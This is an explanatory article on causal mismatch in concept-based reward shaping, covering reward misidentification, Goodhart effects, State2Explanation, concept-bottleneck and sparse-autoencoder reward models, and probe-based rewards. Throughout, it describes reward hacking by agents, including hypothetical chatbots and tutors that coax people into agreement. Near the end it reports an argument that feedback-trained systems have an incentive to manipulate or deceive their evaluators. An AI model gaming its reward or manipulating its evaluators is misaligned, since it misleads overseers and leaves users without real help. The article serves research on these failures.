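# Causal mismatch in concept-based reward shaping

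## Reward shaping, concepts and causal mismatch

Concept-based reward shaping is a way to speed up reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer picks a property that a person can name, such as "the ball is near the paddle" in a video game, and gives the program a small extra reward whenever a detector finds it. Designers usually choose the property because it was correlated with good results in past data. Causal mismatch occurs when the property did not cause those results. The program may then learn to produce the property and collect plenty of reward while making little progress on the task.

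### Rewards that come too rarely or too late

The program that learns is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, chooses an action using a rule called its *policy*, and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode (one game, say, or one conversation). Later rewards are often discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

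Rewards in this scheme may arrive too rarely to learn from. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) separates *sparse* rewards, which are rare, from *delayed* ones, which come only at the end of an episode. Both make it hard to work out which actions led to the reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, mentions robots that must reach for an object, grasp it and place it, and that register a success only after the whole sequence. An untrained robot that moves its arm at random will almost never complete the sequence, so it receives zero reward nearly every time, whether it came close or not.

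In reward shaping, the designer adds a second term F to the task's own reward R. The agent trains on R + F, but the designer still judges its performance on R alone. The agent may find a way to collect F while neglecting R. Bahrpeyma's standard example is a bicycle-riding agent that Randløv and Alstrøm described in 1998. It got extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles to collect that reward repeatedly. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Both are cases of *reward hacking*, in which the agent gains reward through behaviour that lowers the *true reward*. The true reward expresses what the designer wants, whether or not the agent can observe it in training. The classic fix, potential-based shaping, rewards only changes in a score of the state,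 so that these rewards cancel over an episode.

### What counts as a concept

A *concept* is a property of a state, an action or a text that a person can name and a detector can score. In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) used concepts to decide when an agent should get shaping reward. They also required a concept to come from human knowledge of the domain, apply across many situations and bear on the goal. In chess, "king safety" qualifies but "Knight in A4" does not, because a knight's position by itself has no relation to checkmate. For language models, *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) uses attributes of a response, such as helpfulness and correctness, as concepts.

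To say that a concept bears on the goal is to make a causal claim. Das and colleagues want the concept to capture how a move may lead to the goal or inhibit it, and their method relies on human domain knowledge for that link. In chess, a detector can establish that the king is safe, but not that king safety wins games.

A *concept reward* is a shaping reward that adds up concept scores, each multiplied by a weight: F = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … For example, a company might train a chatbot to help customers repair their internet connections. The company wants the connection to still work a week later, but that is a long time to wait for a reward. So its engineers go through old chats between customers and human staff, and notice that when customers wrote something like "great, that's solved", the connection usually held. They build a detector for "the customer says the problem is solved" and give the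 chatbot a point whenever it fires. The human staff are the *reference policy*, the policy whose behaviour produced the data on which the engineers measured the link. The chatbot can behave differently. It may find that asking "shall we call that solved?" gets most customers to say the problem is solved, and that a restart which helps for an hour gets most of the others to say so.

This is causal mismatch because the engineers reward the sentence as if it caused working connections, though in the old chats it only accompanied them. The sentence is also a *spurious concept*, since its correlation with return disappears or even reverses when behaviour or circumstances change.

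### Causal confusion and other names for the problem

"Causal mismatch" and "delayed-outcome grounding" are descriptive labels rather than established terms. Delayed-outcome grounding here means testing or refitting a concept's weight against the result that matters, once that result has had time to appear. Researchers mostly write about causal confusion, reward misidentification, spurious correlations and *proxies*, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the true reward.

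The first of these terms goes back to research on imitation. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) studied programs that learn to copy an expert by predicting the expert's action from what the expert saw. They mostly call the problem "causal misidentification" in the body of the paper. In their driving example, one network sees the windshield and the dashboard, and a second sees the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the training data well, but only the second drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the first network has learned to treat this effect of braking as its cause, so it brakes when the light is on.

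De Haan and colleagues then produced the same failure on purpose. In the control tasks MountainCar and Hopper and in three Atari games, they added the expert's previous action to the network's input. Every network predicted the expert's held-out actions almost without error. Yet in the tasks whose results they plot, the networks with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform equally well or failed completely. In Pong, the network that predicted the expert better played worse. They cite a similar result from Wang and colleagues on simulated driving, where a network given the car's past path predicted held-out driving better, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice the collisions. Held-out data from the same expert contain the same misleading correlation, so a network that relies on it can still score well on them.

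Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, extended the question from policies to rewards. They trained reward models on pairs of robot trajectories, labelled by which was better. They use *reward misidentification* to mean a learned reward that does well on held-out comparisons but leads to poor true reward when an agent optimises it. In one of their tasks, a robot brings a spoon to a person's mouth. Most training trajectories approached from the front, so the model learned to reward a low signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a low absolute distance, and the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the head. The model had ranked 97.6% of the test comparisons correctly. It gave the resulting policy a score of 277 and a policy trained on the true reward a score of 124, but under the true reward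 they scored −27 and 129.

Another line of work starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant in which "causal Goodhart" covers cases where the link between proxy and goal is not causal, so changing the proxy may not change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model learns to reward length, and optimisation produces longer answers that are no better. The closest earlier statement of causal mismatch is probably in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which describes an agent that does worse because it aims at a variable that predicts something of interest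 when left undisturbed but does not reliably cause it.

### Observing and intervening

All these names rest on the distinction between P(Y|C) and P(Y|do(C)), where C means that the concept is present and Y that the outcome is good. P(Y|C) is the probability of a good outcome when C happens to occur. P(Y|do(C)) is the probability of a good outcome if somebody makes C occur, regardless of what normally causes it. In a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects, do(C) means cutting every arrow that leads into C and leaving the rest. De Haan and colleagues apply this to the car example. If someone switches the brake light on or off by hand and watches the expert, they can see that the light does not influence the braking.

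Invented numbers for the chatbot illustrate the gap. Of 1,000 old chats, half are about simple faults and half about hard ones. With a simple fault, 80% of customers declare the problem solved, and 90% of connections hold for a week whether or not the customer says so. With a hard fault, the figures are 20% and 30%. The declaration then occurs in 500 chats, 400 simple and 100 hard, and the connection holds in 390 of them, so P(Y|C) is 0.78. In the 500 chats without it, the figure is 0.42. The difference of 36 percentage points would make the concept look promising to an engineer reading the logs. If the chatbot coaxed the declaration out of every customer, half the faults would still be hard and the connection would hold in 600 of the 1,000 chats, so P(Y|do(C)) is 0.60. The connection would hold just as often if no customer made the declaration, because the difference in the logs came entirely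 from the kind of fault.

An agent in training moves from observing C towards intervening on it, because the reward gives it a reason to bring C about. It cannot perform do(C) directly, because it cannot set the customer's words, only take actions that make them more or less likely. A proper repair and nagging both elicit the declaration, for example, but they can affect Y quite differently. "The effect of C" therefore has no single value until one specifies how C comes about. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the intervention on the action and analyses the reward that follows, in a given state, if the agent's action takes a particular value. For a concept reward, the useful question is similarly which of the actions this agent could take to raise the concept score would also improve the outcome.

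Old logs provide only part of the answer. As de Haan and colleagues note, observation alone is generally not enough to identify causes. Someone has to intervene or make assumptions about the causal diagram that the data cannot confirm.

### Predicting return, causing it, and being safe to reward

Rewarding a proven cause of return can still lead to a bad policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with a terminal goal, which is what the designer wants, and an instrumental goal, which has value only because it leads there. Reaching the terminal goal earns the agent a large reward M, but it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy also gives a comparatively small reward for being at the instrumental goal, an agent that stays there averages M/20. That is more than it would average by pursuing the terminal goal,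 so the best policy under the proxy is never to leave. The designer was right that the instrumental goal leads to the terminal one, but mistakenly treated *value* (the return to expect from a state onwards) as reward. The company's chatbot could fail in the same way if it got a point for every line test. Line tests do help to find faults, but the chatbot could keep running them just to collect points.

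Conversely, rewarding something that has no causal effect can be harmless. For example, if a chatbot gets one point for each chat that a customer starts on a Monday, it gets the same number of points whatever it does, so the ranking of its policies doesn't change. The danger depends on what the agent can do to raise the score and how those actions affect the outcome.

A high correlation between the proxy and the true reward does not rule out reward hacking. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured this correlation over 30 trajectories from each agent, once early in training and once at the peak of the proxy reward. Reward hacking occurred even though the correlation was significantly positive. The correlation was lower at the peak than early in training, but still high. The title of *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which proposes a new definition of reward hacking, also reflects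 that the problem normally starts with a proxy that tracks the true reward under some base policy. The two main checks on a concept therefore go beyond the original correlation, by comparing the concept with delayed outcomes or by removing it to see what changes (*concept ablation*).

### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term *goal misgeneralization* for a related failure that looks much the same from outside, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still competently got past enemies and obstacles to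 the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting.

The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, but the policy learned the wrong thing from it. In causal mismatch the reward itself is wrong, so even a policy that learns it perfectly will misbehave. Tien and colleagues distinguish their subject from goal misgeneralization in this way. Ward, Everitt and colleagues draw a similar line in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* between reward hacking, which exploits a misspecified objective, and misgeneralization, in which a system extrapolates possibly correct feedback in unintended ways.

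A small change to CoinRun would turn misgeneralization into a problem with the reward itself. Suppose a designer finds the coin too sparse a reward and adds a bonus for the concept "moving right", which always goes along with the coin in the training levels. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced misgeneralization by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, where the way to the coin differed from the way to the right-hand end. The bonus would still reward rightward movement on those levels, so more varied training would help less. The failure would also be harder to notice, because a correct reward drops when the agent runs past the coin, whereas a faulty one can stay high, as it did for the robot with the spoon.

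## How a concept becomes a reward

A bonus for "moving right" would be easy to build, because it involves one concept and a detector that only has to compare two positions. Most concept rewards combine several concepts. The designer chooses them, builds a detector for each, gives each a weight, and adds the weighted scores to the task's own reward. If r is the task reward at some step, cₖ the score of concept k and wₖ its weight, the agent trains on

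r′ = r + Σₖ wₖcₖ

Something that merely accompanies success can get into this sum in several ways. Designers usually choose concepts from expert opinion or logs, which mostly describe what good performance looks like. Even if the concept is sound, the detector learns from labelled examples and may respond to whatever accompanied the concept in them. In the chatbot example, most customers who wrote that the problem was solved may also have written "thanks", and a detector trained on those chats might react to the thanks.

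The weights can come from a fit to past data or from trial and error. A regression on the invented chat logs would give "the customer says the problem is solved" a weight of 0.36, although saying so had no effect. In trial and error, the designer trains agents with different weights and keeps the weights that produce the best agent. This gives better evidence because the agents can exploit a bad concept before the designer settles on its weight, but it only helps if the designer compares the agents on the true reward rather than r′.

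The harm a bad concept does then depends on this sum. Suppose the company does add a reward of 1 for each connection that holds for a week, and that nagging raises the share of customers who declare the problem solved from 50% to 90% but lowers the share of working connections from 60% to 55%. Per chat, nagging then adds an average of 0.4w in concept reward and loses 0.05 in task reward, so it raises the total whenever w is above 0.125. The weight from the logs is nearly three times that. Without the task reward, nagging raises the total at any positive weight.

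### State2Explanation

Das and colleagues' State2Explanation method is an early example that covers every step. They tested it on Connect 4, where two players drop tokens into a grid and try to get four in a row, and on Lunar Lander, where a simulated craft has to land on a pad.

A concept must be grounded in human knowledge of the domain. "Capturing a queen" meets this requirement, but an agent's internal estimate of the return from an action (its *Q-value*) does not. A concept must also apply to many states, which rules out a list of where every chess piece stands but allows "checkmate". Moves that matter only because of a later move, such as advancing a pawn to prepare a capture two moves later, are also excluded. This keeps the concepts simple, but the reward then favours actions with a visible and fairly immediate purpose.

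Experts judged which concepts relate to the goal, without a causal test. The Connect 4 concepts come from strategies in a 1988 analysis of the game: holding the centre, making three in a row, blocking the opponent's win, and winning. For Lunar Lander, Das and colleagues took the concepts from the game's existing reward function, which covers factors such as position, speed, tilt, leg contact and fuel use.

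The detector is a *joint embedding*, a pair of neural networks that turn two different kinds of input into lists of numbers of the same length, so that a program can measure the distance between them. One network takes the current and previous states of the game, which together reveal the last action. The other takes a sentence such as "because it blocks the opponent from a win". Training minimises the average of

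(‖s − e‖ − y)²

where s and e are the two lists, and y is 0 if the sentence fits the state and 1 if it doesn't. Matching pairs therefore end up close together and mismatched pairs about one unit apart. For Connect 4, Das and colleagues took about 328,000 positions from the play of an expert agent, labelled them with exact rules about the board, and paired each with eight wrong explanations as well as the right one.

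While a new agent learns, the system finds the explanation closest to each state and looks up the reward for its concepts. In Connect 4, a win is worth 10 points, blocking the opponent's win 5, and holding the centre or making three in a row 1 each. A three in a row that the opponent has already blocked earns nothing, and neither does a move without a concept. These values came from a hyperparameter sweep, the trial and error described above. The joint embedding determines when the agent gets a reward but not how large it is. For Lunar Lander, both the concepts and their values came from the existing reward function.

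In Connect 4, the agent with concept rewards needed about 200,000 fewer training samples than an agent without shaping to reach a similar win rate. The detector retrieved the wrong explanation 13.9% of the time during training, yet the agent learned about as fast as one that received the same kind of reward from error-free expert rules. In Lunar Lander, the detector was right essentially every time, and the agent did about as well as one trained on the original reward function.

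The Connect 4 result is more informative than the Lunar Lander result, because winning is the true goal and the comparison agent had no concept rewards. It shows that this set of concepts and weights helps in this game, but not which concepts are responsible. The Lunar Lander result provides little evidence about the choice of concepts, because they came from the reward function used as the comparison. That experiment mainly shows that a learned detector can reproduce that reward function.

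Das and colleagues also tested the explanations with people. In the Connect 4 study, which had 75 novices, those who saw concept explanations improved significantly more than those who saw none. Improvement was measured as the change in average concept reward per move, using the same expert-defined rewards as the agents. The study therefore shows that people learned to make moves that earn higher concept rewards, which probably helps in Connect 4 but isn't the same as winning more games.

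### Concept bottleneck reward models

Language models rarely have anything like a game score to learn from, so developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses. An ordinary reward model outputs a single number with no indication of its basis. A *concept bottleneck* makes the model score named concepts first and compute its output from those scores alone. The concept reward is then the entire reward, with no separate r to correct it.

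*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* uses ten concepts, among them helpfulness, truthfulness, safety, complexity and verbosity. For a prompt x and a response y, the reward is

r(x, y) = w(x) · c(x, y)

The weights depend on the prompt, so correctness can count for more in a factual question than in a request for a poem. The probability that people prefer response y to response y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the concept scores and the weights together to match both the concept labels and the preferences.

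The responses come from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared pairs of responses on each of the ten concepts. Labelling every pair on every concept is expensive, so the method selects the labels expected to be most informative. The concept scores became accurate faster this way than with randomly selected labels.

The researchers computed the preference labels as a linear combination of the concept labels, so whatever the model learned about the importance of verbosity came from a formula they had chosen. The experiment is a fair test of whether a model can learn concept scores efficiently, but it can't show whether these concepts explain what people prefer, let alone whether they cause good outcomes. With real preferences, the model would have to learn how much each concept matters, and length could distort what it learns.

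### Sparse autoencoders

Another approach is to look for concepts inside the language model. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A single number usually has no clear meaning, because the model spreads many properties of the text across the same numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that converts this list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, then approximately reconstructs the original from it. The entries are called *features*, and the autoencoder learns them without anyone specifying them in advance. Because only a few can be active at once, each tends to represent something fairly specific, such as computer code or an insult.

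Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM in this way. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W(x − b))

where W is a learned table of numbers, b is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. A second table turns z back into an estimate of x, and training minimises the squared error. The longer list has 16 times as many entries as the original, and K is 3/64 of the original length. An original list of 4,096 numbers would thus become 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active. The autoencoder learned from 50 million sequences of ordinary web text. It saw only the activations at the last token of a sentence, which are more likely to reflect the sentence as a whole.

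Zhang and colleagues turned features into a reward by attaching the autoencoder to the middle layer of a language model, discarding the later layers, and training a weight for every feature on pairs of responses. The reward is the weighted sum of the active features. They identified the features only afterwards, by giving GPT-4o the texts that activated each one and asking for a description. SARM therefore weights features before naming them, whereas State2Explanation starts with named concepts. A feature in SARM gets a positive weight if it helps to predict which response people preferred, and nobody judges beforehand whether it is relevant to the goal.

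One published feature, which GPT-4o described as being about communication, privacy and ethical considerations, has a positive weight. It responds to advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also to a stock closing line that offers further help. A chatbot trained on this reward could perhaps increase its score by ending every answer with that offer. Another feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming. Preferred answers in the data may well have contained more of both, but adding a calculation doesn't make an answer correct.

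SARM does make such a problem easier to find and change. Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most closely associated with safer responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of good responses to safety-related prompts rose, while those of other responses hardly changed. A designer who spots a spurious feature could lower its weight in the same way. The experiment shows that designers can control the reward, but it doesn't show how a language model would behave under the changed reward.

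The readable features did not reduce accuracy either. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model ranks better responses above worse ones, the largest version of SARM scored 73.6, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1, the best of the closed models tested. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered the score to 68.4, so the features help predict preferences. However, the benchmark only compares existing responses, and the reward model for the robot with the spoon also did well on such comparisons.

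### Probes and hallucinations

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts whether a particular concept is present. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it needs labelled examples, so the researcher chooses the concept in advance. A probe can be useful even when the model doesn't express the concept in words, because the activations may still contain information about it.

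In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, or false claims that a language model presents as fact. They applied their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. The model answered questions from a set of about 20,000, all of which call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the individual claims in the answers and checked them with web search. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to locate claims and another to estimate whether a claim was false.

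When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to decide in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and write a suitable passage. Two further probes, also trained on Gemini's verdicts, grade the retractions and the corrections. The reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by two other scores, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. The scores are multiplied rather than added so that a high probe score can't make up for gibberish, since a legibility score near zero brings the whole reward close to zero.

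A frozen copy of the original model processes the text written by the model being trained, and the reward probes read the copy's activations. The model being trained can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text. If the probes read its own activations instead, it might learn to change them without making its claims any more accurate.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but that figure includes more than the effect of the reward. Prasad and colleagues break it down as follows:

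| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer improve the rest of it | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections resolve individual false claims | 13 |

The system also generated 32 candidate passages for each flagged claim and used the probes to pick the best. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary from the researchers' employer, adds that inserting corrections from the untrained model already gives a 24.9% reduction through its effect on the rest of the answer. Much of the largest item in the table therefore comes from interrupting the model, with or without training on the concept reward. The 10 points are the cleanest evidence of the reward's own effect. The share of false claims that the model successfully retracted or corrected also rose during training.

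Prasad and colleagues checked whether training had reduced false claims only by making the model say less, or had made it worse in other ways. The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. They also used Gemini to compare 1,000 pairs of answers on qualities such as completeness and clarity, and it chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Results on ten standard benchmarks were mostly unchanged, although the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 69.2 to 67.2.

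These results are good evidence that a concept reward can work. Gemini with web search, rather than the probes that supplied the reward, made the final count of hallucinations, so the gain carried over to a more expensive measure. The concept was also close to the goal from the start, because an accurate correction is nearly what the designers want, whereas a customer saying that a problem is solved is only a sign that it is. However, the evaluation used the same prompts and tools as the labelling, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently could have counted as a success in both, although the researchers audited the labels by hand. They also concede that a model might learn to evade the probes under heavier optimisation.

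Training uses an imitation of Gemini's judgement because it is much cheaper than Gemini itself. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,064.

### Choosing concepts by their relevance to decisions

Most of these methods begin with a list of concepts that somebody considered sensible. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculate which few concepts from a long list an agent needs. They work with agents whose policy takes only yes-or-no concepts as input, such as "the paddle is above the middle". They define a concept as relevant to decisions if, without it, the agent would confuse states that require different actions.

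The concepts an agent needs to choose its actions can differ sharply from those that correlate with return. Suppose the chatbot's customers have one of two routers, and each router needs different instructions. If the chatbot repairs both equally often, router type has no correlation with success, but without knowing the type, the chatbot would give half its customers the wrong instructions. Conversely, polite customers may end up with working connections more often because their faults tend to be simple. Politeness then predicts success, but a chatbot that already knows the fault has no reason to treat polite customers differently.

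To make the idea precise, Raman and colleagues use Q(s, a), the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The distance between two states is the largest difference that any action makes:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The error ε of a set of concepts is the largest distance between any two states with the same concept values. An agent restricted to the concepts provably loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in return compared with the best possible policy, where γ is the discount factor. This bound is loose, since it equals 20,000ε when γ = 0.99, but it gives a reason to keep ε small. The DRS algorithm picks a limited number of concepts so that states with the same concept values are as close together as possible. The chosen concepts must also distinguish a fixed share (75% in the main experiments) of the pairs of states in which the policy acts differently.

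They tested DRS on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), a grid world with a key and a door, the Atari games Pong and Boxing, and a simulation of insulin dosing, allowing a quarter of the available concepts each time. With error-free detectors, DRS did poorly in Pong but beat the best alternative in the other four, by between 5% (Boxing) and 159% (CartPole). One of the alternatives repeatedly added the concept that most reduced the variation in Q-values, which is fairly close to choosing concepts because they predict return.

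Q-values are better evidence than a raw correlation because they compare what happens after different actions in the same state. However, they don't rule out every concept that merely predicts the outcome. If 90% of simple faults and 30% of hard ones end in a working connection whatever the chatbot does, the distance between the two kinds of fault is 0.6. In DRS, that distance counts in favour of separating them, even though the distinction doesn't change the best action. The requirement to separate states with different actions only partly counteracts this. The calculation also depends on an already trained reference policy, because the Q-values are that policy's and the states come from its behaviour.

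DRS selects concepts to use as inputs to a policy, and a concept that is useful as an input may be unsuitable for a reward. The chatbot needs information about which router a customer has, but giving it a point for every customer with a particular router would not reward anything it does. In the grid world, the door's location helps the agent decide where to go once it has the key, but that doesn't make one door location better than another.

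## Why a concept can predict return without producing it

The location of a door is plainly the wrong thing to reward. Most concepts that designers consider are more plausible, and they can't tell from a concept's correlation with return what causes it. At least five causal structures can produce such a correlation. In some, the concept has no effect on return, and in others it has an effect that the reward misrepresents.

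### A common cause

Suppose a program tutors students in algebra, and its designers want the students to pass a test several weeks later. They have records from human tutors. Half of the students in those records had prior knowledge of the material (K). Of these students, 90% told their tutor "I understand" (C) and 80% passed the test (Y). Of the others, 10% said that they understood and 30% passed. Within each group, students who said it passed no more often than students who didn't. Prior knowledge caused both the statement and the pass:

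C ← K → Y

Of the students who said "I understand", 90% had prior knowledge, so

P(Y | C = 1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

For the students who didn't say it, the figure is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35. The designers use the difference, 0.4, as the weight of the concept, and add a reward of 1 for each pass. But as in the chatbot example, getting everyone to make the statement would not change the share who pass:

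P(Y | do(C = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

During training, the program learns to skip the practice exercises and ask "That makes sense, doesn't it?" instead. Nearly every student agrees, but fewer pass.

| | Human tutors' policy | Prompting for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say "I understand" | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Share who pass | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Average reward per student | 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.75 | 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.83 |

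The designers would see the average reward rise by about 11% while the number of passes fell by almost a fifth.

The same correlation would work for choosing students. If a school admitted to an advanced course only the students who said "I understand", 75% of them would pass the test. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish this kind of selection from intervention. When a metric and a goal share an unnoticed cause, the metric still works for selection as long as the cause varies among the candidates. If the cause is the same for all of them, the metric carries no information about the goal. For instance, among students who all have prior knowledge, saying "I understand" does not predict who will pass.

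*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives an example in which informative answers are both longer and better. Picking the longest of several answers should improve quality if some are more informative than others, but not if they are all equally informative. The paper predicts that a causal failure would look much like ordinary noise in its experiments, where the best-scoring answers owe part of their score to luck. A graph of proxy reward against true reward may therefore show that something has gone wrong, but not that a mistaken causal assumption caused it.

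The tutoring designers could find their mistake by testing students' knowledge beforehand and comparing students with similar scores. They can't make this comparison if the records contain no trace of that knowledge. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) studies this situation, in which an *unobserved confounder* influences both what the demonstrator does and what happens next. The paper also shows that a hidden common cause can make a useful concept look worthless or harmful.

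Their example is a robot that learns to walk down a hallway with small and big steps. When the robot is unstable, only one of the two step sizes will steady it, and which one varies at random. A competent demonstrator knows the right size and always takes it. An incompetent one always takes the wrong size. The robot that learns from the records can see the steps but not which size the situation required. Li and colleagues calculated how much return each set of records would lead a standard method to expect from being stable or unstable:

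| Source of the estimate | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| True model of the environment | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Records of the competent demonstrator | 10 | 10 |
| Records of the incompetent demonstrator | −42 | −23 |

Stability helps the robot, but the competent demonstrator recovers so reliably that stability seems to make no difference. A designer with only the incompetent demonstrator's records would conclude that the robot should get a penalty for becoming stable. More records from the same demonstrator would not correct either estimate, because different environments could produce the same records. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) lists human demonstrations, legacy systems and differences between robots' sensors as possible sources of hidden confounders.

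Sometimes the common cause is visible but so closely tied to the concept that the data can hardly separate them. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found such a case in Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay:

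opponent's position ← ball's position → best position for the agent's paddle

In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99. Delfosse and colleagues built agents that choose actions using a readable decision tree, whose inputs are concepts such as the distance between two objects. The tree showed that their Pong agent relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then hid the opponent's paddle while the opponent kept playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, and so did the scores of ordinary neural-network agents.

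These policies used the opponent's position as an input rather than a reward. But the same system lets a designer reward any of its concepts, using a weighted sum like the one in the previous section. A designer who chose concepts by their correlation with return would have almost no reason to prefer "close to the height of the ball" to "close to the height of the opponent".

### A consequence of success

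In the tutoring example, the program could do nothing about prior knowledge, so it could raise the concept score only by methods that had nothing to do with learning. Other concepts result from something that the agent can bring about. If the designers reward "the student solves the last exercise", the causal diagram might look like this:

good teaching → mastery → correct solution

Mastery also leads to a pass in the later test. The program can now earn the reward legitimately by teaching well. But a hint that gives away the answer also leads to a correct solution, without any mastery and in less time. In the records, where tutors rarely gave answers away, the concept is a consequence of success, and solving the exercise is evidence of learning. The harm from rewarding the concept depends mostly on which way of producing a correct solution the program finds first and how much effort each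 takes.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two places where someone can break a chain from a goal to a metric. One is the metric itself, as when a teacher changes students' grades. The grades improve but no longer measure learning, and the students learn nothing more. The other is an intermediate step, as when a teacher dictates the answers during an exam. The exam is still marked correctly, but the answers no longer depend on what the students know. Neither action necessarily reduces learning. In reward shaping, the loss usually comes from what the agent stops doing, just as students would lose out if the teacher stopped setting practice exercises.

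Human approval is an important concept of this kind, since people tend to approve of good work after seeing it. Ward and colleagues draw the corresponding diagram for systems that learn from human feedback:

behaviour → the person's beliefs, mood and preferences → feedback

The person has to observe the behaviour before judging it, so the system can always affect the feedback by affecting the person. A summary that misses the key points may still win approval because it sounds credible. A system that recommends posts may get more likes by making its users more emotional. Ward and colleagues argue that the incentive to influence the person exists even in a single exchange, though it is stronger in longer interactions. Giving the person a second AI system as an adviser makes deception harder, but the first system can still influence the person's feedback, and it now has a reason to deceive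 the adviser too.

These diagrams are slightly simplified where the outcome comes late, because a test in June cannot cause a correct solution in May. Mastery in May causes both, so it is another common cause. The tutor can change mastery, unlike the common cause in the first example.

### A means rewarded as if it were the end

Some concepts do produce return, and the mistake lies in rewarding them each time they occur:

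means → end → return

Delfosse and colleagues give an example from the Atari game Kangaroo. According to the game's documentation, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. She can punch the monkeys, which presumably helps her get past them, and each punch that lands scores points. Agents tend to learn to punch monkeys on the bottom floor because this earns more points than climbing. They achieve fairly high scores without completing the level.

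Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how small the reward for the means can be and still ruin the policy. They write r(s) for the reward in a state and V(s) for its value, which they measure relative to the best policy's long-run average reward. A proxy reward r̂ *conflates* the two if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

(1 − β) r + βV

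The number β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. At β = 0 the proxy would be the true reward, and at β = 1 it is the value. For any β in between, the agent gets some reward just for being in a promising position.

Their example with an instrumental and a terminal goal, which the first section outlined, has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

- **The common state** has reward 0. If the agent chooses "move", it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise remains where it is.
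- **The instrumental goal** has reward −1. "Move" always leads to the terminal goal, and "stay" keeps the agent where it is.
- **The terminal goal** has a large reward M. The next step always takes the agent back to the common state.

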